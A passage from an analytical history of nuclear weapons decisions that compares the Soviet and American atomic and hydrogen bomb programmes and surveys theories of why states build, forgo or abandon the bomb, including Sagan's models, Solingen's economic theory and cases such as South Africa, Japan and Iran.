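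The differences are much clearer in how each state treated its people. Soviet secret policemen were posted in every nuclear plant as "Beria's representatives". Beria distrusted his physicists. When one told him to feel how warm a piece of plutonium was, he objected that they might have heated it. It was rumoured that he had drawn up a list of punishments in case the first test failed, with execution for the men who would otherwise become Heroes of Socialist Labour. Holloway doubts the list existed but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their position. Some could still refuse the work. Andrei Sakharov, later the country's best-known dissident, turned down the atomic project more than once, and Pyotr Kapitsa left the Special Committee after complaining to Stalin that Beria was a conductor who couldn't read the score.

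The Soviet programme involved over 600,000 people in 1951, according to official figures. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany, and more than 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union. Over 200,000 worked in construction, and about 100,000 in laboratories and plants. The figures do not separate free workers from prisoners, but inmates of the Gulag, the Soviet system of forced-labour camps, built much of the new nuclear complex. Avraami Zavenyagin, whom Stalin named first deputy director for the industry, had earlier run the construction of the Arctic nickel works at Norilsk with prison labour. The Manhattan Project employed around 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. The two totals aren't strictly comparable, because the Soviet one dates from two years after the first Soviet test and about half of it is mining.

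Soviet mining made up for a uranium shortage that the Americans never had. The Americans had a stock of rich ore from the Belgian Congo, whereas in August 1945 Soviet officials did not know where their uranium would come from. In December Groves claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. Soviet teams had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov thought had saved a year on the first reactor. They later found large deposits in the mountains of their German occupation zone. They also took about 200 German specialists to the Soviet Union. *The Moscow Times (2019)* quotes a Russian nuclear specialist, Pavel Oleynikov, who judged that the Germans had sped up the project but that the Soviets could have done without them.

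Espionage helped the Soviets more. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, described the American plutonium bomb in detail and warned of a problem with plutonium that the Soviets could not have discovered themselves because they had no plutonium to study. The USSR Council of Ministers' *On Development of Soviet Atomic Weapons* (1946) defined the first two Soviet bombs as counterparts of the American plutonium and uranium bombs. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the plutonium design because they were under pressure to work quickly. According to estimates reported by the Federation of American Scientists, spying saved the Soviets about two years.

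Stolen drawings could not supply plutonium, however, so the Soviets had to build their own facilities for producing fissile material. According to StrategyPage, such production accounted for 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's two-billion-dollar cost. Problems shut down the first Soviet production reactor for a year, and the Soviets had no highly enriched uranium until 1951. We could learn little from the rouble cost even if the accounts were complete, because officials set the prices and the state could force prisoners to work.

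Kurchatov had promised a bomb for 1947. The Soviets tested it on 29 August 1949, two years behind their own timetable, but the test still astonished the Americans. It came four years after Stalin's edict, while the first American test came three years and nine months after Roosevelt's conversation with Bush. The Soviets had the advantage of a working design, but their country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. The dates alone therefore cannot show whether Soviet planning was faster or slower than the American method.

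### The decision to build the hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb is in some ways a better test than the atomic bomb. The two governments were at peace with each other, both had atomic bombs or were about to, and this time some advisers on one side argued in writing that the new weapon was too destructive to be worth having.

A hydrogen bomb, which American officials called the "Super", uses an atomic explosion to make light atoms fuse. Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on 23 September 1949. Twelve days later Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, urged his colleagues to make an intensive effort on the Super to stay ahead. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos during the war.

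The General Advisory Committee (1949) reported on 30 October that none of the members present would endorse a high-priority programme to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once designers could ignite the fuel, which was cheap, they could add more of it to make the explosion larger, limited only by the difficulty of carrying the bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment never to build it. They argued that the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage, and that if the Soviets used such a bomb, the United States could inflict a comparable reprisal with its stock of atomic bombs.

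In the same report, the committee asked for more fissile material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield. Its members preferred atomic weapons to the more destructive Super because they thought atomic weapons were more useful. They were also unsure whether the Super would cost less for each square mile it destroyed.

In a separate opinion, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the hydrogen bomb "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the President to invite other countries to pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States would very probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge, even without inspectors, and could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had.

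The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Truman that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable and that American abstention would not stop others. In the notation of the game set out earlier, they disagreed with Oppenheimer's majority about L, the loss to a state whose rival alone has the weapon. The majority thought that the atomic stockpile kept L fairly small, while the Chiefs thought it enormous. Truman settled the matter in a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, without reading the supporting analysis. According to *The New York Review of Books*, he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, and when everyone nodded he replied that "we have no choice".

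*Bohr's Opinion and the Technical Council of the Special Committee* recounts a Soviet meeting in December 1945 where a hydrogen bomb was proposed but only some basic measurements were ordered. In 1948, after Fuchs had passed on notes about an American design, two groups began to study the problem. Sakharov, in the group that did not see the notes, thought of putting fusion fuel and uranium in alternating layers, which became known as the Layer Cake. In the summer of 1949 a conference at the weapons laboratory recommended going ahead, but Beria was busy with the atomic test and did not act on the recommendation.

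The Soviet leadership responded quickly to Truman's announcement. *The Race Accelerates* (1996), a history by Goncharov, a physicist from the Soviet programme, dates the Special Committee's discussion to within four days of it. On 26 February 1950 the government ordered work on two designs, one of which, the Layer Cake, was to have a yield of one megaton, equivalent to a million tons of TNT. In a letter to Stalin, as Holloway summarises it, Beria warned that the weapon would be very difficult and expensive to build, but said the Soviet Union needed it because the enemy was going to have it. Stalin decided to build the weapon because he expected the Americans to, within a month of Truman's decision, which was prompted by the possibility that the Russians might build one.

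| Date | State | What it tested | Explosive yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, a two-stage experimental device too large to use as a weapon | about 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | Layer Cake, a single-stage bomb that an aircraft could carry | about 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a two-stage device | about 15 megatons |
| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | A two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft, deliberately reduced to about half its full power | about 1.6 megatons |

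In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel before it burns. Fuchs's notes were of little help in discovering this. The American physicist Hans Bethe, quoted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that the design Fuchs had known was mistaken and must have led the Russians to the same failure as the Americans. According to Goncharov, Soviet scientists kept working on a design of that kind until the winter of 1953–54. The Bravo explosion then convinced them that an efficient method existed and that the Americans had it. They concluded by elimination that it had to involve two stages, and worked out how in March and April 1954. This was a looser kind of copying than in 1949, since they learned from the Americans that a solution existed but found it themselves.

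### Was there a chance to stop?

McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, argued in *The New York Review of Books* in 1982 that the American and Soviet governments may have missed a great opportunity. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between the two options he was given, to build the hydrogen bomb or to renounce it unilaterally. But nobody had offered him a ban on thermonuclear tests. Such a ban would have needed no inspectors on Soviet soil, and it would have come close to banning the bomb itself, since neither side could be sure of having the weapon without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had proposed most of this, but no one asked them to elaborate and they did not lobby for it.

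If Herbert York was right, proposing a ban carried less risk than Truman's advisers supposed. York, a physicist who had directed the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, defended the Oppenheimer committee's advice in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and in his book *The Advisors*. After comparing both countries' tests, he concluded that even if the Americans had done nothing until the Soviet explosion of August 1953, they would have had time to produce an equivalent weapon, and their much larger atomic stockpile would have protected them in the meantime. Bundy accepted the technical argument but thought the policy was politically hopeless, because a president who held back alone and then watched the Soviets succeed would have suffered severe political damage.

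Records released since Bundy wrote complicate his claim that there was no sign of Soviet hesitation. Beria did not act on his scientists' recommendation for months, and did so only when the Americans acted. The decisive insight of 1954 also followed an American test. American restraint would probably have delayed the Soviet two-stage bomb, perhaps by years. But Sakharov had devised his Layer Cake design before Truman decided anything, and as far as the evidence shows, he did so without help from spies. Beria was focused on the atomic bomb, and once it had been tested he would have had scientists and factories free for the next project, so it is hard to believe that he would have ignored the recommendation for long.

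Bundy's ban also depended on each side detecting the other's tests, which the Soviet Union could not yet do reliably, though Bundy could not have known this in 1982. The Americans could detect Soviet tests in 1949. In early 1953, months after Mike, Soviet officials were still unsure that it had been a thermonuclear explosion, and they had no figure for its yield. They did not have aircraft collecting radioactive debris until 1954. For several years, Stalin would have had to trust the Americans to keep the ban, while they could check whether he was keeping it. Both sides would also still have had powerful weapons under a ban. According to Goncharov, the United States tested a very powerful pure fission bomb in 1952, and Soviet designers completed one of several hundred kilotons in 1953.

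Holloway began his research sympathetic to Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist who had hoped that telling Stalin about the atomic bomb might lead to international control, but he came to doubt that hope. He believes Stalin would have wanted his own atomic bomb whatever anyone said, which also weakens the case for lasting restraint over the hydrogen bomb. A delay seems to have been possible, and would have overlapped with Stalin's death in March 1953, but nobody tested the possibility. Holloway found no substantive discussion between the American and Soviet governments about what the bomb meant for them from Hiroshima until the United Nations talks of June 1946, and neither raised an alternative with the other before the hydrogen bomb decisions.

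### Where the impulse came from

Matthew Evangelista's 1988 book, *Innovation and the Arms Race*, compares how the United States and the Soviet Union developed new nuclear weapons. He found that the impetus in the United States came from researchers in companies and government laboratories and from military officials who took up their ideas, while in the centralised Soviet system it came from the top, in response to foreign developments. *How technology fuels the arms race*, an article from the same year, attributes the Soviet pattern to a research system so hierarchical, secretive and compartmentalised that it discouraged new ideas. The same centralisation let leaders concentrate resources and respond to an American weapon by mass-producing their own.

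The hydrogen bomb fits the scheme well. In the United States, Strauss and a few enthusiastic physicists, among them Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, had to persuade a divided administration, while in the Soviet Union one letter from Beria to Stalin was enough. But Soviet scientists also had plenty of ideas, which led to Sakharov's Layer Cake and the later search for a two-stage design. Unlike American physicists, who could seek allies in Congress and the Pentagon, they could not build a coalition for their proposals. The leadership became interested only when there was a foreign threat.

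If Evangelista is right, the two systems were prone to different mistakes. The American system was more likely to build a weapon that no rival yet had, because the weapon's advocates could win support at home, while the Soviet system was more likely to build one merely because a rival had it. Holloway sees a strong element of imitation in the Soviet programme and gives a later example. For most of the 1950s the Soviet stockpile was about a tenth the size of the American one, but after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 Soviet leaders decided to match the American numbers. Holloway thinks they had no list of targets that required so many weapons and wanted the Americans to treat them as equals.

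Comparing technologies within the Soviet Union also holds the regime, the planners and the ideology constant. The country tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957, but it was persistently behind in computers and most consumer goods. In the late 1960s, Soviet officials chose to copy IBM's System/360 computers, which had been announced in 1964. The first copies appeared in the early 1970s, when IBM was already selling its next series. A general weakness of planned economies in advanced technology does not explain this difference, because it should have delayed the bombs and rockets too.

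Part of the gap arose because leaders gave weapons the best scientists and materials and left ordinary industry the rest. The kind of task probably mattered too, since a bomb project has one customer and a result that anyone can see, while a computer industry has to satisfy thousands of users who want different things. Evangelista, in a summary published by Taylor & Francis, traces the Soviet lag in military innovation to differences in how the two countries organised research, and observes that Soviet industry was set up to mass-produce goods of fairly simple design. Many Soviet observers connected the quality of American weapons with the general level of the American civilian economy. Microelectronics and computers had obvious military value by then, yet Soviet leaders could not catch up by giving orders. The economic system seems to have mattered least for weapons that a closed project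 could make from start to finish, and more for those that depended on a broad civilian industry.

### How much a copied pair can prove

The archives support the idea that a communist state and a capitalist one can reach the same weapon by different routes. They also make the Soviet bomb weaker evidence about political systems than it first appears. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, the less willing state had a 0.5 probability of building the bomb instead of 0.9. If seeing an American bomb would have raised that 0.5 to 0.8, the Soviet decision is only about 1.1 times as likely (0.9 ÷ 0.8) if systems don't matter as if they do, so an observer should hardly change his mind.

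Some of the similarity between the two arsenals also came from physics. There are few ways to make a plutonium bomb, and both countries settled on two-stage designs for multi-megaton weapons after trying others. Two states that wanted such bombs for different reasons would still have built similar ones.

The American decision of 1941 is harder to explain by imitation, since no country yet had an atomic bomb to copy. The decision rested on a false belief about Germany, a good estimate of how long the work would take, and an economy that could spare the effort. German officials knew roughly what an atomic bomb might do but put their resources into rockets. The American decision is, however, a single case.

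## States that built the bomb, gave it up or never tried

### How many tried

Most countries that have explored building nuclear weapons did not acquire them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Philipp Bleek (2017) counted thirty-one countries that had at least explored a weapons programme since the late 1930s. Seventeen of them launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Another summary of the paper gives sixteen launches, and scholars code some of the cases differently. On either count, about a third of the countries that explored the bomb acquired it, as did roughly three in five of those that launched a programme.

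Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* extends the record to 2023. Its categories of considering, pursuing and possessing roughly match the steps of exploring, pursuing and adopting described earlier. A country that improves its capabilities without a dedicated programme counts as considering the weapons. One with a dedicated programme counts as pursuing them, even if it aims only to be able to build them at short notice. Possession requires a nuclear explosive that the country can deliver. A country need not have tested a weapon, and a test alone is not enough. South Africa therefore counts although it never exploded a bomb, and India's 1974 test did not by itself make it a possessor. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan do not count as possessors because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their soil.

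The dataset is less useful for studying countries that could have built the bomb but never tried, because it gives them the same code as countries that could not have tried. The political scientist Scott Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, cited an estimate that about thirty countries had the industry and scientists to build nuclear weapons in a crash programme. Eight had nuclear weapons at the time, so more than twenty could have built them but had not. Some of these, such as Sweden, had explored the idea. Canada had taken part in the Manhattan Project and soon ran its own reactors, but never set up a weapons programme.

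Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and their political and economic systems vary widely.

| State | First test | System when it built the bomb | System now |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Democracy, market economy under wartime controls | Democracy, market economy |
| Russia (Soviet Union until 1991) | 1949 | Communist one-party state, planned economy | Authoritarian presidency, market economy with large state firms |
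| Britain | 1952 | Democracy, market economy with nationalised industries | Democracy, market economy |
| France | 1960 | Democracy, market economy with state planning | Democracy, market economy |
| China | 1964 | Communist one-party state, planned and largely closed economy | Communist one-party state with large private firms and foreign trade |
| Israel | None acknowledged | Democracy, economy with large state and trade-union sectors | Democracy, market economy |
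| India | 1974 | Democracy, protected economy with five-year plans | Democracy, more open market economy |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Alternating civilian and military rule, mixed economy | Civilian government with a powerful army, mixed economy |
| North Korea | 2006 | Communist family dictatorship, planned economy | Unchanged |

South Africa is the tenth country on Bleek's list. Under white minority rule, it had a market economy with large state firms. Like the American and Soviet pair, the list is limited because it leaves out similar states that did not build the bomb.

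Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI (2026) concluded that states are relying more on nuclear weapons, after decades of efforts to reduce their numbers and role.

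Iran was the most uncertain case in late 2026. It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, under which all but five members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, in February. In October a hardline faction argued that the recent wars proved Iran needed a nuclear deterrent, as Khatiri (2026) reports in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* for the Middle East Forum, an advocacy group. A member of the parliament's security committee replied that leaving the treaty could turn other countries against Iran. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, asked the authorities to study leaving, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026). Iran was still a member at that point, and its official position was that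 it did not seek the bomb.

### Sagan's three models

Sagan challenged a near-consensus among American officials and scholars that states build nuclear weapons when they face a serious military threat they cannot meet in another way, and otherwise willingly do without them. He compared this "security model" with two alternatives. In the domestic politics model, laboratories, officers and politicians promote the bomb because it serves their own interests. In the norms model, leaders build or refuse it because of what they think a modern and legitimate state does. He concluded that each model explains some cases well and others badly.

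China fits the security model well. The United States threatened it with nuclear attack at the end of the Korean War and again during the Taiwan Strait crises of the mid-1950s, and its Soviet ally wavered. Although China was poor, it therefore had an obvious reason to want its own deterrent. The border clashes with the Soviet Union came after the first Chinese test in 1964, so they can explain only why China kept building nuclear weapons.

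Sagan objected to how scholars had tested this model. Leaders who build a bomb have a strong incentive to say they did it for national security. A historian who works backwards from the decision can usually find a threat that "must" have caused it or, if the country held back, a threat that "must" have faded.

He thought India fitted the domestic politics model best. India had fought a war with China in 1962, and after the Chinese nuclear test American intelligence thought India could test a bomb within a few years. But India did not test one until 1974, and it made no consistent effort to get a security guarantee from a nuclear power. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri thought an arsenal would cost too much. Homi Bhabha, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied for one with a cost estimate for fifty bombs that excluded the reactors. His successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed any nuclear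 explosion, even one described as peaceful, and stopped the preparations.

After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists who wanted a test lobbied Indira Gandhi, whose government was soon struggling with recession, riots and a rail strike. She approved the test without asking the armed forces how nuclear weapons would affect their plans, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion. Public support for her rose by a third in the month after the test.

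Sagan concedes that the evidence is circumstantial, since Gandhi never explained her decision. The Chinese bomb still mattered, because Bhabha would have had a much weaker case without it. India fits the claim that a weapon's destructive power puts pressure on states to adopt it better than the claim that destructive power is enough to make them do so, unless ten years of hesitation count only as delay.

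Under the norms model, states can acquire the same weapons without competition forcing them to. Sagan drew on sociologists who noticed that poor countries with few scientists still set up national science boards, and that some run airlines that make little economic sense, because their leaders believe a modern state should have such things. Leaders may want nuclear weapons for a similar reason. Sagan argued that France built them mainly to remain a great power. French leaders started secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, so the programme cannot have been a response to the Suez crisis of 1956, when American and Soviet pressure made France withdraw from Egypt. Other European states faced a similar Soviet threat and had similar reasons to doubt American protection, but did not build a bomb in response.

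That comparison is less informative for West Germany, which had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. President Charles de Gaulle also gave a security argument when he asked whether a future American president would risk American cities to keep Paris free. France had been occupied in 1940, so independence was probably a matter of both pride and safety.

By the 1990s, a state that wanted international standing had reason to give up the bomb. Ukraine became independent in 1991 with more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1990 its politicians had promised that the country would be non-nuclear, largely to set it apart from Moscow. By the summer of 1993 as many as 45 per cent of Ukrainians wanted to keep an arsenal. But because of the NPT, keeping one would have made Ukraine an outcast like North Korea and Iraq, rather than a great power as France had become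 with its bomb. Western governments threatened economic losses if Ukraine kept the weapons and offered money to dismantle them. The parliament voted in November 1994 to join the treaty, and the last weapons left by June 1996.

Several well-known scholars had warned that Russia threatened Ukraine's independence and that only nuclear weapons could protect it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, so they were right about the danger. It is much less clear that Ukraine could have taken control of the weapons, maintained them and survived the isolation that would have followed.

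### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six and stored them in pieces at a secret site. If Soviet or Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, the government planned to reveal the weapons, and if necessary test one over the ocean, hoping to frighten the United States into intervening.

When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993, he attributed it to the Soviet threat, particularly after Cuban troops entered Angola in 1975, and to South Africa's isolation. He said the country reversed course because of a ceasefire in Angola, the agreement on Namibia's independence and the end of the Cold War. This account fits the security model well.

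Sagan found several facts that this account leaves out. South Africa's Atomic Energy Board began preliminary research in 1971 with the approval of the minister of mines. The prime minister approved a small number of explosive devices in 1974, the year before the Cubans arrived. Scientists from the programme said they had originally meant the explosives for mining and other civilian work. Nobody consulted the military about the design, and the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. It therefore looks as if officials already had the devices when they decided to use them to frighten the Americans.

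Domestic politics also affected the end of the programme. De Klerk asked for a report on dismantling the bombs soon after he took office in September 1989, before the Berlin Wall fell. His officials destroyed the weapons before international inspectors could watch, and burned the design documents and records of decisions before de Klerk told the public. Sagan infers that they feared leaving a bomb to the African National Congress, which was likely to win a free election, and perhaps that white extremists might seize one. This is plausible, but the timing doesn't rule out the security explanation, because the agreement on Namibia dates from 1988 and the threat on the border was already fading.

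South Africa gave up the bomb when it no longer had a dangerous rival, so it is weaker evidence than people often assume against the claim that destructive power is enough to make rivals adopt the same weapon. It shows that a state can give up an extremely destructive weapon that is no longer useful. The political system mattered in an unusual way, because the outgoing rulers may have distrusted their successors more than they feared a foreign enemy.

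### Solingen on open and closed economies

Argentina and Brazil provide clearer evidence that factors other than threat can affect whether a state pursues nuclear weapons. Both ran programmes in the 1970s that could eventually have produced such weapons, and in 1990 they jointly declared that they would abandon them. Sagan pointed out that neither country had become much safer since the 1970s. Argentina had lost the Falklands War of 1982 to Britain, a nuclear power. But both had new civilian governments whose supporters included banks and exporting firms that wanted access to world markets.

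Sagan took this explanation from Etel Solingen, who makes the best case that the economic system affects whether a state builds the bomb. To stay in power, some leaders rely on growth through foreign trade, investment and technology. A weapons programme puts all of these at risk, costs money and damages the state's reputation. Other leaders rely on protected industries, the armed forces and nationalist feeling. Their supporters have less to lose from sanctions, and a bomb can be an asset in nationalist politics. Open economies therefore resemble the trading state in the game set out earlier.

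Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, limited her argument to "fence-sitters", countries that had some nuclear capability but had not committed to either building or renouncing nuclear weapons. She accepted that military competition almost entirely explains why the first five nuclear powers built theirs, so her theory does not cover the standard example of the United States and the Soviet Union. She also distinguished open from closed economies, rather than capitalist from communist ones. South Korea under the military ruler Park Chung-hee was open in her sense, although the state directed much of its industry.

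Solingen developed the theory in *Nuclear Logics*, a book of nine case studies, and defended it in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers. She writes that East Asian leaders mostly based their power on growth through the world economy, while Middle Eastern leaders relied on self-sufficiency, internal markets and nationalism. She thinks this explains much of the difference in their nuclear ambitions over nearly four decades.

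Japan had the industry to build a bomb and faced a nuclear-armed China, but it did not build one. Solingen regards this restraint as almost inevitable, because the American alliance, the ruling party's focus on growth, public revulsion at nuclear weapons and institutional limits all favoured it. She treats the growth strategy as central because Japan made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when doubts about the alliance were greatest. President Nixon and other American officials had signalled that they would tolerate a Japanese bomb, and perhaps welcome one.

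South Korea and Taiwan were more vulnerable and came closer to building a bomb. The United States forced South Korea's President Park to cancel a secret plutonium programme in 1976, according to *The Nuclear Arms Race Is Accelerating*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. Taiwan worked towards a nuclear option under constant threat of invasion from China. American pressure was strong in both places, but it has failed in others. Solingen argues that these two governments gave way because they depended on exports and foreign capital, so a break with Washington and the world market would have destroyed the basis of their rule.

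Solingen uses North Korea as a counterexample within the same region. China and the Soviet Union protected it, and China had fought for it in the Korean War. Yet its leaders began nuclear work long before the Soviet collapse gave them strong reason to fear abandonment. Solingen connects this early start with *juche*, the doctrine of self-reliance on which the Kim family built its rule from the 1950s.

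### Objections to Solingen

The political scientist Jing-dong Yuan, one of Solingen's reviewers, answered that weaker states facing serious threats will have strong incentives to pursue nuclear weapons as long as conflicts continue and military capabilities differ. Solingen argues that this cannot explain why so many weak and threatened states have gone without them. She lists Vietnam, Singapore, Chile, Egypt and Jordan, among others, as states that had no outside guarantee. The list is weaker evidence than she suggests, because Chile had no nuclear-armed enemy and Jordan lacked anything close to the industry required. Her stronger objection is that defenders of the security model rarely say in advance how much danger should lead a state to build a bomb. If they call a country acutely insecure only after it has tested one, no case can count against their model.

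Yuan also read her as attributing restraint in East Asia to either domestic politics or the American alliance. She rejects that choice because Japan's leaders wanted the alliance partly so they could concentrate on growth, which made it part of their economic strategy. By her account, security guarantees have been neither necessary nor sufficient for restraint. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa gave up their nuclear ambitions without one, while superpower commitments did not stop North Korea, Pakistan or Iraq.

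Even with this reply, comparing Japan, South Korea and Taiwan with the Middle East can't show how much protection and trade each contributed. All three had American protection and access to the American market, and a nuclear weapons programme would have put both at risk. Solingen concedes that the alliance explanation easily accounts for these cases. Argentina and Brazil are better evidence because they had no American security guarantee to lose, although they also moved from military to civilian rule in the same decade. Changes inside the Middle East are hard to interpret too. Egypt ratified the NPT in 1981, after President Anwar Sadat had begun to open the economy, but he had also made peace with Israel in 1979.

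Another reviewer, Christopher Ford, wanted the theory to be more useful for prediction and doubted whether it would hold in a new nuclear age. Solingen claims only to predict what is probable. She had already described how the theory might fail or economically open governments might turn to the bomb, for instance if leaders misjudged their use of nationalism, lost power to protectionists or suffered a global recession. Her predictions can be hard to apply. India, for example, began opening its economy in 1991 but tested nuclear weapons again in 1998. A defender of the theory can point out that a Hindu nationalist party led the government by then, but a critic can fairly ask whether the prediction should have been based on the ruling party or the economic opening.

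The theory is also better at explaining why states do not acquire the bomb than why they would give it up. China has become one of the world's largest trading countries since the late 1970s, and its arsenal is growing quickly. Other countries already trade with it as a nuclear power, so keeping the weapons does little harm to its trade. A country without them could still lose a great deal of trade by starting a programme.

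### Threat, power and protection

In 2014 the political scientists Nuno Monteiro and Alexandre Debs proposed a more demanding version of the security model. Earlier versions focused mainly on whether a state was in danger. Monteiro and Debs argued that a state must be both willing and able to complete a programme while others try to stop it. It is willing only if it faces a serious threat that it cannot trust any ally to deal with. It is able only if it has enough military strength to make an enemy hesitate to attack during the programme, or an ally who will protect it until the programme is complete.

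Their theory explains why some of the most threatened states have no bomb. A weak state without a protector has the strongest motive to build one, but it is also the least likely to finish because its enemies can attack first. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq never got nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was strong enough in the late 1940s to inflict heavy losses in response to a preventive attack. Pakistan was weaker than India, but the United States needed its help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan during the 1980s. That partnership gave Pakistan some protection but did not settle its conflict with India.

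Allied states also fit the pattern. West Germany was powerful enough that the United States had to reassure it with troops and commitments to keep it from building the bomb. South Korea was weaker and depended on American protection, so the threat of losing that protection was enough to stop it.

The attacks on Iran resemble the Iraqi case. *Iran says US not complying with nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that inspectors were due to visit a newly declared Iranian nuclear site on 13 June 2025, the day strikes on the country began. More strikes followed in February 2026. An attack that stops a nuclear programme also gives the programme's supporters another argument for a deterrent, one that Iranian hardliners have made. A state that has no bomb because its enemies destroyed its facilities hasn't shown restraint, so its case isn't evidence against the idea that threatened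 states want the weapon.

Monteiro and Debs give the economic system a smaller role than Solingen does, but the two theories can be combined. An ally's threats do more harm to a government that depends on trade, and leaders with different economic aims may disagree about whether an ally is reliable enough. Security alone seems to me nearly enough to explain the choices of a strong state with a mortal enemy and no ally. Solingen's theory is more useful for states that are moderately threatened or have protection they don't fully trust.

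### American pressure

Nuclear weapons have spread slowly partly because the United States, which built them first, has long tried to keep other countries from getting them. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes Manhattan Project officials trying to secure the rights to all significant known deposits of uranium ore because they feared a Soviet bomb. After the war, the United States moved to cut off promised nuclear cooperation even with Britain, its wartime partner, but Britain built its own bomb.

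*The End of Inhibition?* (Anderson, Bell and Tretter, 2023) lists the methods the United States has used to stop other states from building the bomb, including alliances, sanctions, sabotage, threats of preventive war, and conditions on the sale of civilian nuclear technology. The paper credits this policy with helping to persuade or coerce West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their programmes. The methods can work against one another. An alliance may reassure the ally but frighten its enemy into wanting a bomb, and civilian exports may spread the knowledge needed to build one.

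They think the policy is becoming less effective. The United States supplied four of the 33 foreign-built power reactors begun since 2000, while Russia and China supplied 19. In 2014 Washington had to accept a non-binding statement from Vietnam that it would not enrich uranium, because Japan and Russia were willing to sell reactors with fewer conditions. China's purchases of Iranian oil have also weakened American sanctions.

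It is risky to treat the number of non-nuclear states as a measure of how little governments want the bomb, because some of them wanted it and gave in to pressure. A larger number of nuclear states could also mislead. If the United States had not tried to stop other states from building bombs and a dozen more had built them, people would probably now cite those bombs as proof that the technology could not be resisted.

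### Protection by someone else's bomb

Japan is a counterexample to the strict version of the claim, that every capable state with a dangerous rival must acquire its own nuclear weapons. It has no warheads, nuclear crews or stocks, so it has not adopted the weapon in the sense used here. But Japan has not decided that nuclear weapons are useless for its defence. Like the protected state in the earlier game, it relies on an ally's promise, in this case an American one, to use them if necessary.

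Some NATO members are closer to adoption. Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands host American bombs and train their own pilots to drop them, though only the American president can release the weapons. This could reasonably be called adoption by proxy, or even partial adoption. "Adoption by proxy" fits Japan less well, since Japan can't decide whether its protector will act. De Gaulle complained about that uncertainty.

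A defender could revise the claim to say that every capable and threatened state will seek the protection of nuclear weapons, either its own or an ally's. This is more plausible, but it gives up the idea that rivals must end up with the same weapons. States without a formal guarantee provide the best test of the revised claim. India refused bilateral guarantees after 1964 because they conflicted with its non-alignment, and still took ten years to test a bomb. Taiwan did not acquire nuclear weapons after the United States ended their mutual defence treaty, although American support continued.

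Sweden is the hardest case for both forms of the claim. It had advanced industry and its own reactors, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic and belonged to no alliance. Its scientists began work related to nuclear weapons in 1945, and senior officers wanted a bomb in the 1950s. The governing Social Democrats were divided and put off the decision, and Sweden signed the NPT in 1968. Sweden therefore meets the conditions set at the start for refuting the sufficiency version. It is less decisive against the weaker claim about protection, because Swedish planners privately expected Western help in a war.

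Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the wish for protection more explicit. Sweden and Finland, long known as non-aligned supporters of nuclear disarmament, joined NATO after 2022, though neither has built a bomb. The SIPRI researcher Tytti Erasto told DW that their nuclear policies had changed drastically. In South Korea, the US guarantee is in question, and recent polls show more than 70 per cent support for an independent arsenal. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, the United States promised closer nuclear consultation, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build its own weapons. If South Korea lost confidence in that promise and built a bomb, its earlier restraint would seem to have come much more from relying on US protection than from rejecting the weapon.

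## Statistical studies of who seeks nuclear weapons

The cases of Sweden, India and South Africa each support a different explanation of why states build or reject nuclear weapons, so a scholar's choice of cases can determine the answer. Since the early 2000s, political scientists have tried to avoid this problem by comparing all countries. They look for factors that make a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and many have tested whether regime type is one of them.

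### How the studies work

These studies typically use a table in which each row is one country in one year, such as Brazil in 1978. One column records whether the country had a nuclear weapons programme that year. Other columns record possible causes, such as how democratic or rich the country was, how often it clashed with other states, and whether a nuclear power had promised to defend it. A statistical model estimates how much each possible cause changes the chance of a programme when the others stay the same.

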